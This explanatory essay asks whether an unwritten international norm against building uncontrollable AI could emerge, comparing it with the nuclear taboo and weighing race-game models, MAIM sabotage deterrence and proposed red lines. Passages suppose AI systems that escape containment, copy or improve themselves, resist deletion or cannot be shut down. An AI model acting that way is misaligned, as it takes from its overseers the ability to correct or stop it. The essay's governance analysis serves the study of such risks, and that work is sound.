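# Can an unwritten international norm against building uncontrollable AI emerge?

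## What an unwritten international norm is and what this one would forbid

An international norm is a shared belief about what a given kind of actor, such as states or companies, should or should not do. Many norms are written into treaties, but some are not. The best-known unwritten norm concerns nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since August 1945, although no treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids it. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Scholars call the unwritten prohibition on first use of nuclear weapons the "nuclear taboo".

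Scientists, campaigners and a few legislators now want to prohibit building uncontrollable AI, meaning AI that its makers and governments could not reliably correct, contain or shut down. Their usual example is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, which many leading AI companies openly aim to build. No treaty forbids this. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bans no kind of system outright, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits that began in September 2025, describe it as "essentially technology-neutral". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues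 (2025) have drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence, but they concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. This has drawn interest to the prohibition on using nuclear weapons, which has held for eighty years without a treaty, because perhaps a prohibition on uncontrollable AI could do the same.

### Norms, habits, bargains and laws

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a belief about non-use and distinguishes it from non-use itself. A state might not fire a nuclear weapon for decades because no occasion arose or because its enemy would have fired back, and neither reason would show that anyone thought firing it was wrong. Inferring a norm from inaction is even less justified with AI. Nobody has known how to build a superintelligence, so the fact that nobody has built one is no evidence of a norm against it.

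Better evidence of a norm is that people feel obliged to justify conduct that seems to break it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States wanted to keep them and went to some trouble to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. Similar evidence for an AI norm would be a company or government that felt it had to show why its project was not an attempt at uncontrollable AI, or why it deserved an exception.

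Several things look like a norm from outside. A habit is only a regular pattern of behaviour, and breaking it surprises people but does not outrage them. In a tacit bargain, each side holds back because the other does, and either may stop without believing it has done wrong. A political declaration is a public statement of intent with no legal force. The presidents of the United States and China made one in 2024, when they agreed that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Such a declaration may express a norm, or it may be diplomacy that is forgotten within two years. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it.

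Customary international law is harder to tell from a norm, because it too is unwritten. It arises when states generally follow a practice and do so out of a sense of legal obligation. States have refrained from using nuclear weapons in practice, but they do not agree that the law requires it. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, and the nuclear powers have consistently voted against those resolutions. In 1996 the World Court found their use "generally" unlawful but could not reach a definite conclusion about a state whose survival was at stake. Tannenwald therefore calls the taboo a de facto prohibition, not a legal one.

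Written agreements can still support an unwritten norm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreements that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones and several arms control deals all reinforce the taboo on using nuclear weapons. None of them forbids all use, but each adds a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb. An AI norm without its own treaty could draw on related documents in much the same way.

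A taboo is an especially strong norm. It covers something people see as dangerous, they expect awful or unpredictable results from breaking it, and they come to follow it without weighing the pros and cons. The nuclear taboo also has a bright line, and any crossing of it, however small, counts as a change in kind. Tannenwald thinks that part of the taboo's effect comes from people's belief in it. Political and military leaders began to speak of a "taboo" in the early 1950s, when hardly any tradition of non-use existed, and their belief in it could then influence their choices. That belief in a taboo can form before there is much record of keeping it is some encouragement to people who want a norm against building a machine that does not exist yet.

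### Two reasons to comply

Political scientists distinguish two logics by which an actor may keep a norm, using terms from James March and Johan Olsen. Under the logic of consequences, the actor considers what it would lose by breaking the norm. Under the logic of appropriateness, the actor considers what is proper for someone in its position, and rules out some options without weighing their consequences.

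The head of an AI company might have to decide whether to train a system that the company's own staff doubt they could control. A company head who decides by weighing consequences would have to estimate the risks of prosecution, a hostile response from a rival government, and losing control of the system. If the safety team becomes more optimistic, or a competitor pulls three months ahead, the calculation may favor training the system. A company head who regards such a project as simply not done would still have a reason to refuse, at least for a while.

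Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating calculation and a sense of what is appropriate as rival explanations. Campaigners for a norm calculate how to change what others find appropriate, which they call "strategic social construction". Reputation also involves both, since a government may want other governments' good opinion for the benefits it brings and for its own sake. A state that fires a nuclear weapon at a non-nuclear enemy might gain by it, whereas a builder who loses control of an AI system is among the victims. Self-interest could therefore do more to restrain AI builders than it did to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, provided that builders believe the danger is real and applies to the system they are building.

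### How a norm spreads, and who stops it

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, and different people drive each of them.

In the first stage, emergence, individuals or organisations called norm entrepreneurs persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. The rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral is largely due to his efforts. Norm entrepreneurs act out of empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They need an organisation to work from, and they often have to violate the standards of their day, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

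If enough states adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments adopt it without much pressure from their own citizens. States that already hold the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise those who join and shame those who do not. The latecomers are motivated by legitimacy, conformity and esteem. They want to be accepted as respectable members of the international community, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. Lawyers, officials and other professionals absorb it in their training and follow it out of habit.

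Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at no less than about a third of all states, as a rule. Two cases carry most of the weight. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention that launched the American campaign; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Land mines went much faster. Sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty that December. (The paper has them ratifying it, but in December 1997 they signed; the treaty took effect only in 1999.)

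The one-third figure is sometimes given too much weight. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. A third of today's 193 UN members is about 64 governments, and 64 governments with no advanced AI industry could endorse a ban without much effect on who builds what. The second half of their hypothesis matters more for AI. It holds that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical for the land mine ban because they produced mines, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade.

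For superintelligence the critical states are the United States and China, where Scher and colleagues say most frontier development is centred. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the Ottawa treaty, and Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from this that critical states need not be unanimous. That precedent is less reassuring for superintelligence. Each country that gives up mines prevents some injuries whatever the others do, but a ban on superintelligence may protect nobody if one capable builder ignores it. Scher and colleagues base their draft on the premise that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, must not happen even once.

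The life cycle also bears on whether a norm can stay unwritten. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, in most cases a norm must enter the rules of international organisations, the law or the foreign policies of states before it tips, because until then people do not know what counts as a violation or how to respond to one. Their exception is women's suffrage, which tipped before it entered international rules. But everyone already knew what a vote was, and there is no comparable agreement on what superintelligence is.

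A norm may not complete the cycle. Many of the women who won the vote also ran a powerful campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a critical mass abroad. Later scholars complained that researchers had mostly studied norms that succeeded. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) argues that the field of norm dynamics had a name and a theory for campaigners but not for their opponents, and it supplies both. "Norm antipreneurs" defend the existing order, and they have the advantage wherever that order is entrenched. They can also reframe a proposed norm, as when activists tried to establish global labour standards. Opponents, mainly in developing countries, recast the proposal as rich-world protectionism, and it largely failed. In AI, the entrenched order is the freedom to build. Those who want to keep it do not need a rival norm, because they succeed if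 nothing changes.

### What the prohibition might say

According to research reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink, clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, so this norm's prospects depend a lot on what exactly it would forbid. People have proposed several answers, which differ in substance.

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Because it would end when these conditions are met, it is a moratorium, even if meeting them may take decades. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher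 in Sydney who signed the statement, nevertheless described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal ban and not a temporary pause. The institute said it aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence, which is almost by definition the aim of a norm entrepreneur.

Senior Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 ruled out particular abilities and conduct rather than superintelligence as such. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from this meeting, one of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It says that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and ...", and that none should take steps to increase its own power unduly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no specific line, but its organisers list examples.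 One of them, the "termination principle", comes closest to a ban on uncontrollable AI in the plain sense. It would forbid anyone to develop a system that people cannot switch off at once if they lose meaningful control of it.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI so far beyond humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Parties to their proposed agreement would not develop it, deploy it or try to. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce such a system, the parties would also give up activities that "materially advance" toward it, including any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many.

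In September 2026 two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, combined several of these ideas in a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion covers much less capable AI than the 2025 statement does, and read literally, it might cover some models already on sale. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Still, many international norms began as domestic ones.

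These wordings would forbid different systems. A system that outthinks everyone but stops when told to would breach the 2025 statement but not the termination principle. The termination principle would instead rule out a much less capable program that spreads from server to server and resists deletion, which the 2025 statement would allow. The Beijing scientists would object to the second system, and to the first only if it had one of the forbidden abilities. Strictly speaking, a norm against "uncontrollable AI" is the termination principle or something close to it. Most campaigners have preferred to name superintelligence, assuming that nobody could control it under present conditions.

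### Building, possessing, deploying, using

The wordings also differ in the act they forbid, and this is where AI departs furthest from the nuclear model. The nuclear taboo forbids only the use of nuclear weapons, so states may still own them and even prepare openly to fire them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does restrict possession, but it exempts the five powers that had the bomb first, pending disarmament. A taboo on use alone can work because people who have a bomb must still decide to use it, and the taboo bears on that decision.

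Norms on the use of AI, such as one against AI control of nuclear launches, exist or are under discussion. A norm on deployment would let companies build dangerous systems in the laboratory as long as they did not release them. Neither addresses the central worry about uncontrollable AI, that the system might act or escape before anyone has decided to use it. If nobody can contain a system, running it even in a laboratory is dangerous, and possessing it is hard to separate from using it. This is why the 2025 statement and the termination principle cover development, and why Scher and colleagues want a rule strict enough to prevent even accidental superintelligence. They contrast this rule with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans using and transferring such lasers but would not stop a state from testing one. Sanders and Casar also cover possession. Under their proposal, a new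 federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that came to exist.

A norm against building must therefore apply earlier than the nuclear taboo does, to work that happens indoors and looks like ordinary research for most of its duration. There are four competing views on whether such a norm could emerge without a treaty. The first is that rivals who each fear losing control of their own AI will hold back for their own sakes, and can match one another's restraint without any agreement. The second, modelled on Tannenwald's history of the bomb, is that fear is not enough, and that campaigners and weaker states must first make the act shameful, against the resistance of the powerful. Sceptics hold the third view, that competition will prevent the norm from forming because anyone who holds back gives the advantage to those who do not. The fourth view, represented by Scher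 and colleagues, accepts the danger but trusts only a written treaty with inspectors, because no government will stake its survival on a belief it cannot check.

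## The view that rivals' shared fear of losing control is enough

On the most optimistic of these views, governments need only believe that building uncontrollable AI would ruin them too, and have some confidence that their rivals see the danger the same way. Nobody has to persuade governments that building it is wrong.

### Bargaining without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how rivals can settle on a limit they have never discussed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Noon stands out, so each person expects the other to think of it, even though eleven o'clock would work just as well. In tacit bargaining, rivals use such options, called focal points, to limit a conflict. Each side stops at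 a conspicuous line, watches whether the other stops there too, and keeps to the line as long as the other does.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) describes an unspoken rule from the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China, but Chinese raids had to start from North Korea, so Chinese pilots coming from Manchuria touched their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their targets. The border was a line both sides could see, and they respected it despite some inconvenience.

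Schelling's example of tacit arms control comes from Europe. From 1962 the Kennedy administration pressed NATO to pay for large conventional forces, so that it would not have to rely on nuclear weapons in a war. Throughout the 1960s Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on non-nuclear forces there, especially on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, which would have been a waste if any war was bound to become nuclear. Schelling infers that Soviet leaders tacitly accepted that a European war could stay non-nuclear. He calls the build-up "unacknowledged but reciprocated arms control" and considers it the most important East-West arms understanding of the Cold War, except possibly the treaty limiting missile defences.

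The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because conventional bombers are useful for winning a war as well as for limiting one. Even a general who expects nuclear weapons to be used in the second week of a war wants to win the first week's fighting. But the case suggests that two rivals can both invest in a limit while one of them denies that it exists. Governments that talk publicly about winning an AI race might likewise be holding back from its most dangerous part.

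NATO could count Soviet bombers, but rivals would find it harder to notice that a government had quietly given up on superintelligence. AI is not easy to count, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and assessments of what a system can do are often wrong. A government that had given up might look much like one that had not, because both would be buying chips and building data centres.

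Self-interest may also explain less of the restraint between nuclear powers than this view requires. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, recalls that John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once. Von Neumann saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Field thinks this reasoning was sound on its own assumptions. If a first strike has some chance of disarming the enemy, and both sides are rational and care only about themselves, each should strike first. But Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered a preventive war and neither would launch one, so Field concludes that rational self-interest cannot fully explain the restraint. This weakens the bomb as a precedent for restraint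 through fear alone, but it does not refute the view about AI, because its proponents think the AI race is a different kind of game.

### A weapon that endangers its maker

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. In its example, a state loses 1 by building the bomb, and a state that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. But a bomb in storage mainly threatens the enemy, whereas uncontrollable AI also endangers its maker. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a new danger, in addition to the familiar arms-race dangers that a rival may win and that the race may start a war.

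Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this into an argument against racing, using premises taken from people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about their own survival. Without these assumptions there would be little reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from them, without defending them.

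One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, that rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It would hold off only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know how far the project had progressed, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that does not grasp the stakes is not racing, so there is no race to win. Hiding a project of that size is probably impossible. And if the rival expects to win, the race is close and leaves no time for caution.

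If the military premise is true, losing control is also worse and more likely. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat those of its maker. For one state to gain such a lead, progress would have to be extremely fast, or other states would catch up or intervene. The faster the progress, the less time there is to work out how to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people so much power at home that Katzke and Futerman doubt American democracy would survive.

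They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which other writers call an assurance game. Each state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps these last two figures, but the text makes the intended values clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. It could therefore accept quite imperfect evidence of the rival's restraint.

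Katzke and Futerman want to supplement fear with an agreement that includes verification, meaning checks on whether each side complies, but they suggest that its main role might be to establish trust that then sustains itself. They also give an example in which fear leads a country to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it, though better evidence about China might change their minds.

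### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, presents a model that leaves open how large the danger is. Two identical countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The winner receives a benefit A and the other a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger. Both countries agree on all these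 values.

If both countries are being careful and one breaks away, its chance of winning rises from one half to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears the cost c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is larger, neither has a reason to break away first, and careful development by both is stable. If A were 100, B were 20 and x were 0.3, the gain would be 16, so a c of 17 would be enough to keep both careful. But however high c is, being careful alone never makes sense in this model, because one accelerating country imposes all of c on both. The careful country faces the same danger as if it had accelerated too, and is less likely to win.

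Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. If AGI seems distant and caution is more profitable for now, these profits can sustain restraint even when a single choice would have been a prisoner's dilemma. As AGI comes to seem closer, its own prize and danger matter more, which makes restraint harder for leaders who think the prize is larger and easier for those who think the danger is. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival does, but it must detect the rival's acceleration before AGI arrives.

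In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, which greatly limits its relevance to a norm against building. Its careful option is a slower and safer race rather than abstention, and the model shows that this race is stable. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about whether to build superintelligence at all, which is closer to the prohibition that campaigners want.

### An illustration with numbers

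A simple example with invented values shows how much that choice depends on the estimated risk. Suppose winning the race is worth +10 to a state, losing it −10, and loss of control −90 to each side. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| What a state does | Risk of losing control is 20% with one racer, 25% with two | Risk is 5% with one racer, 8% with two |
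|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as its rival does | 0 | 0 |
| Races alone | −10 | +5 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −26 | −14 |
| Races, as its rival does | −22.5 | −7.2 |

At a 20% risk, a state that races alone has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 90, for an expected payoff of 8 − 18 = −10. It therefore does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, the state can expect to lose 22.5 by racing too and 26 by holding back, so it does better to race. This is an assurance game, and holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 26% confident that its rival will hold back.

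If the leaders estimate the risks at 5% and 8% and nothing else changes, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone gains 5, and racing is also the better response to a rival who races. Racing alone is advantageous whenever the risk is below 10%. Katzke and Futerman say that both powers would prefer restraint if the chance of disaster were merely "non-negligible". Few people would call a 5% chance of losing control of the world negligible, but with these values it does not stop the race.

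At the other extreme, a state could fear losing control enough to hold back even without trusting its rival to do the same. If a second racer raised the risk of losing control from 20% to 30%, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced, because joining in would add more danger than the chance of winning was worth. One state racing alone would still put everyone at risk, but it would not draw in the other.

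Leaders' fear of defeat matters as well as their fear of AI. Katzke and Futerman assume that states see total subjection to an enemy as the worst possible outcome, on a par with extinction. This assumption makes states afraid of losing control of AI, but it also makes them afraid to trust a rival. If losing the race counts as −90 instead of −10, the confidence a state needs in its rival at the higher risk rises from 26% to about 79%.

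### Whose estimate of the risk decides

This view therefore depends on what leaders believe, and experts disagree about what leaders should believe. In a large survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, depending on the question. The survey did not ask about a race between governments, and the 10% line in the example comes from invented values. Still, informed people disagree enough about the risk to put them in different strategic games.

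Two leaders can disagree in the same way, with one accepting the higher estimates in the table and the other the lower ones. The optimist races, because on those numbers racing is best whatever the rival does. The pessimist would have preferred mutual restraint but knows the optimist will race, so he compares −26 for holding back with −22.5 for racing and races too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race that the other side considers disastrous. The RAND model excludes this case by assuming that both countries see the same risks, and Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among its limitations.

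Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a related problem when one side is ahead. They argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. In the paper's model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a pausing state can still win but takes no such risk. They describe four "worlds": both states pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses and the laggard races, which they call Subversion.

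Their formulas show how bad loss of control must be for each outcome. If two rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory, a mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one side instead has a lead that would bring it victory 88% of the time at equal speeds, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does once loss of control is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, but the laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader pauses while the laggard races, so the leader may lose its lead. Rendall and colleagues think that China, the most likely laggard, is not yet determined to race to superintelligence.

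The "moratorium" in this model is also weaker than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely. A real prohibition would require both to forgo winning for as long as nobody knew how to control the system, so the model probably understates how much states would sacrifice by holding back.

Roussel and colleagues expect that a larger number of capable states would leave less room for a stable moratorium. In the example above, a state needs to be only 26% confident that nobody else will race. If it has five rivals instead of one, and they decide independently, it needs to be about 76% confident that each will hold back, assuming that one racer does as much harm as before. The number of actors could grow quickly if companies count as separate actors. A company's founders may value winning differently from their government, and so may politicians who face an election before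 the danger arrives.

Even well-meaning actors with the same values would face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten laboratories independently estimate the risk, that the true risk is too high to justify building, and that each has a 10% chance of underestimating it badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 65%. Other laboratories may overestimate the risk, but their caution does not stop one that underestimates it from building and exposing everyone to the danger, so restraint depends on the least cautious actor able to build.

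Shared fear could still do more if the most optimistic leaders became less optimistic. Roussel and colleagues think beliefs are moving in this direction. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the Bletchley Declaration, which twenty-eight countries signed later that year; and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but none required a government to give up a lead. A bargain that rests on leaders' estimates of risk can also change when the leaders do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Roussel and colleagues give as their American example, lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

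### Sabotage in place of inspectors

A more coercive version of this view is meant to restrain even a state that does not fear its own AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state bids for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

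The proposal is partly a forecast. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank review from IAPS, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to attack such projects out of fear for their survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan as a way to turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They suggest measures such as communication between the rivals and building data centres in remote areas, where a strike would not kill civilians.

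The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs even for rivals who are not very afraid of losing control. In the lower-risk column of the table, racing alone is worth +5. Suppose a rival has an even chance of stopping the project, and a wrecked project is worth −6 to its owner. Racing alone is then worth −0.5, and mutual restraint becomes stable. Neither side needs an inspector or has to trust the other's good sense.

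But each side must be able to tell when the other has gone too far. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems improve AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, objects in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) that automation increases gradually and that no single step may seem to justify an attack. By the time it is obvious that a state has crossed the line, its rivals may have little time to respond. MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot yet detect.

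Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model, so the United States doesn't attack. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American policymakers in January 2025, although it was a public product and not a secret weapon. If each side expects the other to strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first.

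Sabotage also might not stop a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In simulation exercises described in the MIRI essay, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept building, only more slowly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result in a RAND model of the two countries. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a game played once, both choose sabotage. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it must threaten something worse, which raises the risk of war.

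In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also written at MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) think such a regime would slow AI development but rate the risk of war under it as high. They point out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their systems from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for foreign governments to observe and damage them. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to bury its data centres, scatter them or guard them better. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals can watch more easily. That would also hold up many harmless uses of AI, so states would have to give up more to prevent a danger that some of them doubt. And if the threat of attack were their only reason to comply, a state that found a way to hide or protect its project would no longer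 have a reason to do so.

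## The view that moral stigma must be built, as it was for nuclear weapons

Unlike the threat of sabotage, moral stigma might restrain even a state that had nothing to fear from its rivals. The best-documented example is the nuclear taboo. Tannenwald argues that it arose largely through the efforts of antinuclear campaigners, the United Nations and states without the bomb, rather than from the nuclear powers' interests alone. For much of the 1950s, the United States government tried to undo it. If she is right, people who want a norm against uncontrollable AI cannot just wait for governments to become frightened.

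### How the bomb became a weapon apart

In August 1945 the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. American firebombs had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo that March, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima, and air force planners expected to drop atomic bombs on cities in much the same way. Others compared the bomb to poison gas, a weapon of the First World War that the main armies in Europe did not use in the Second. A group of atomic scientists suggested in June 1945 that public disapproval might one day rule out the bomb too. The War Department feared the same comparison, and it tried to play down reports from Japan of deaths from radiation.

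President Truman began to treat the bomb differently from other weapons. The day after the attack on Nagasaki he ordered a halt to atomic bombing, and he told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he took custody of the bombs away from the military, gave it to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and reserved the decision to use them for the president. But he also started an immense nuclear build-up and made these weapons the centre of American defence strategy.

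In August 1948 a United Nations commission then gave the distinction a name, defining "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. American officials had supplied the original phrase, and the engineer who drafted it was thinking mainly of biological weapons. The definition put atomic weapons in the same class as poison gas, which governments had already banned as inhumane. It also covered atomic weapons of any size, including small atomic shells.

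In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban nuclear weapons, which reportedly gathered 500 million signatures. The petition served Soviet strategy, and signatures collected under communist governments are poor evidence of what the signers thought. But it also appealed to many people elsewhere. That November, Truman told reporters that he was actively considering using the bomb in Korea and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. This was untrue, according to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), but Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb.

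The mass movement came after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products. Campaigners taught the public to think of the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive, which again made it resemble gas. By the mid-1950s, polls showed most Americans opposed to using nuclear weapons first.

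John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, saw the stigma forming and set out to destroy it. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and that October he said the government must "remove the taboo". Eisenhower soon approved a policy of considering nuclear weapons to be as available as other munitions, and in 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the new, smaller bombs need not cause vast destruction.

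The campaign failed. By 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had. Under public pressure, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests in 1958, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere. In September 1964 President Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and added that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling was struck by that number because Johnson was treating restraint as something valuable that had built up over those years and that one explosion would destroy.

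### Four pathways, and what each would need from AI

Tannenwald finds that the nuclear taboo grew through four pathways that reinforced one another. One is societal pressure, in which citizens and campaign groups make an act more politically damaging until leaders adapt, whether or not those leaders are persuaded. Protests against fallout did this to nuclear testing. For AI, people would have to see building a system, and not only misusing it, as a danger to themselves. Many already do, which gives AI campaigners more public support than antinuclear campaigners had in 1945. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which about 64% of Americans felt that nobody should build superintelligence until someone could prove it safe or controllable.

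But people can tell a pollster that something is wrong without acting on it. NATO adopted a policy of first use of tactical nuclear weapons in December 1954, around the time most Americans were turning against first use, and Eisenhower and Dulles gave way only under pressure from an organised movement. Parents in the 1950s could worry about fallout in their family's milk, but a training run leaves nothing comparable behind. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that vivid failures of more limited AI systems could start the backlash. They might, but people angry at a chatbot may demand better chatbots rather than a ban on superintelligence.

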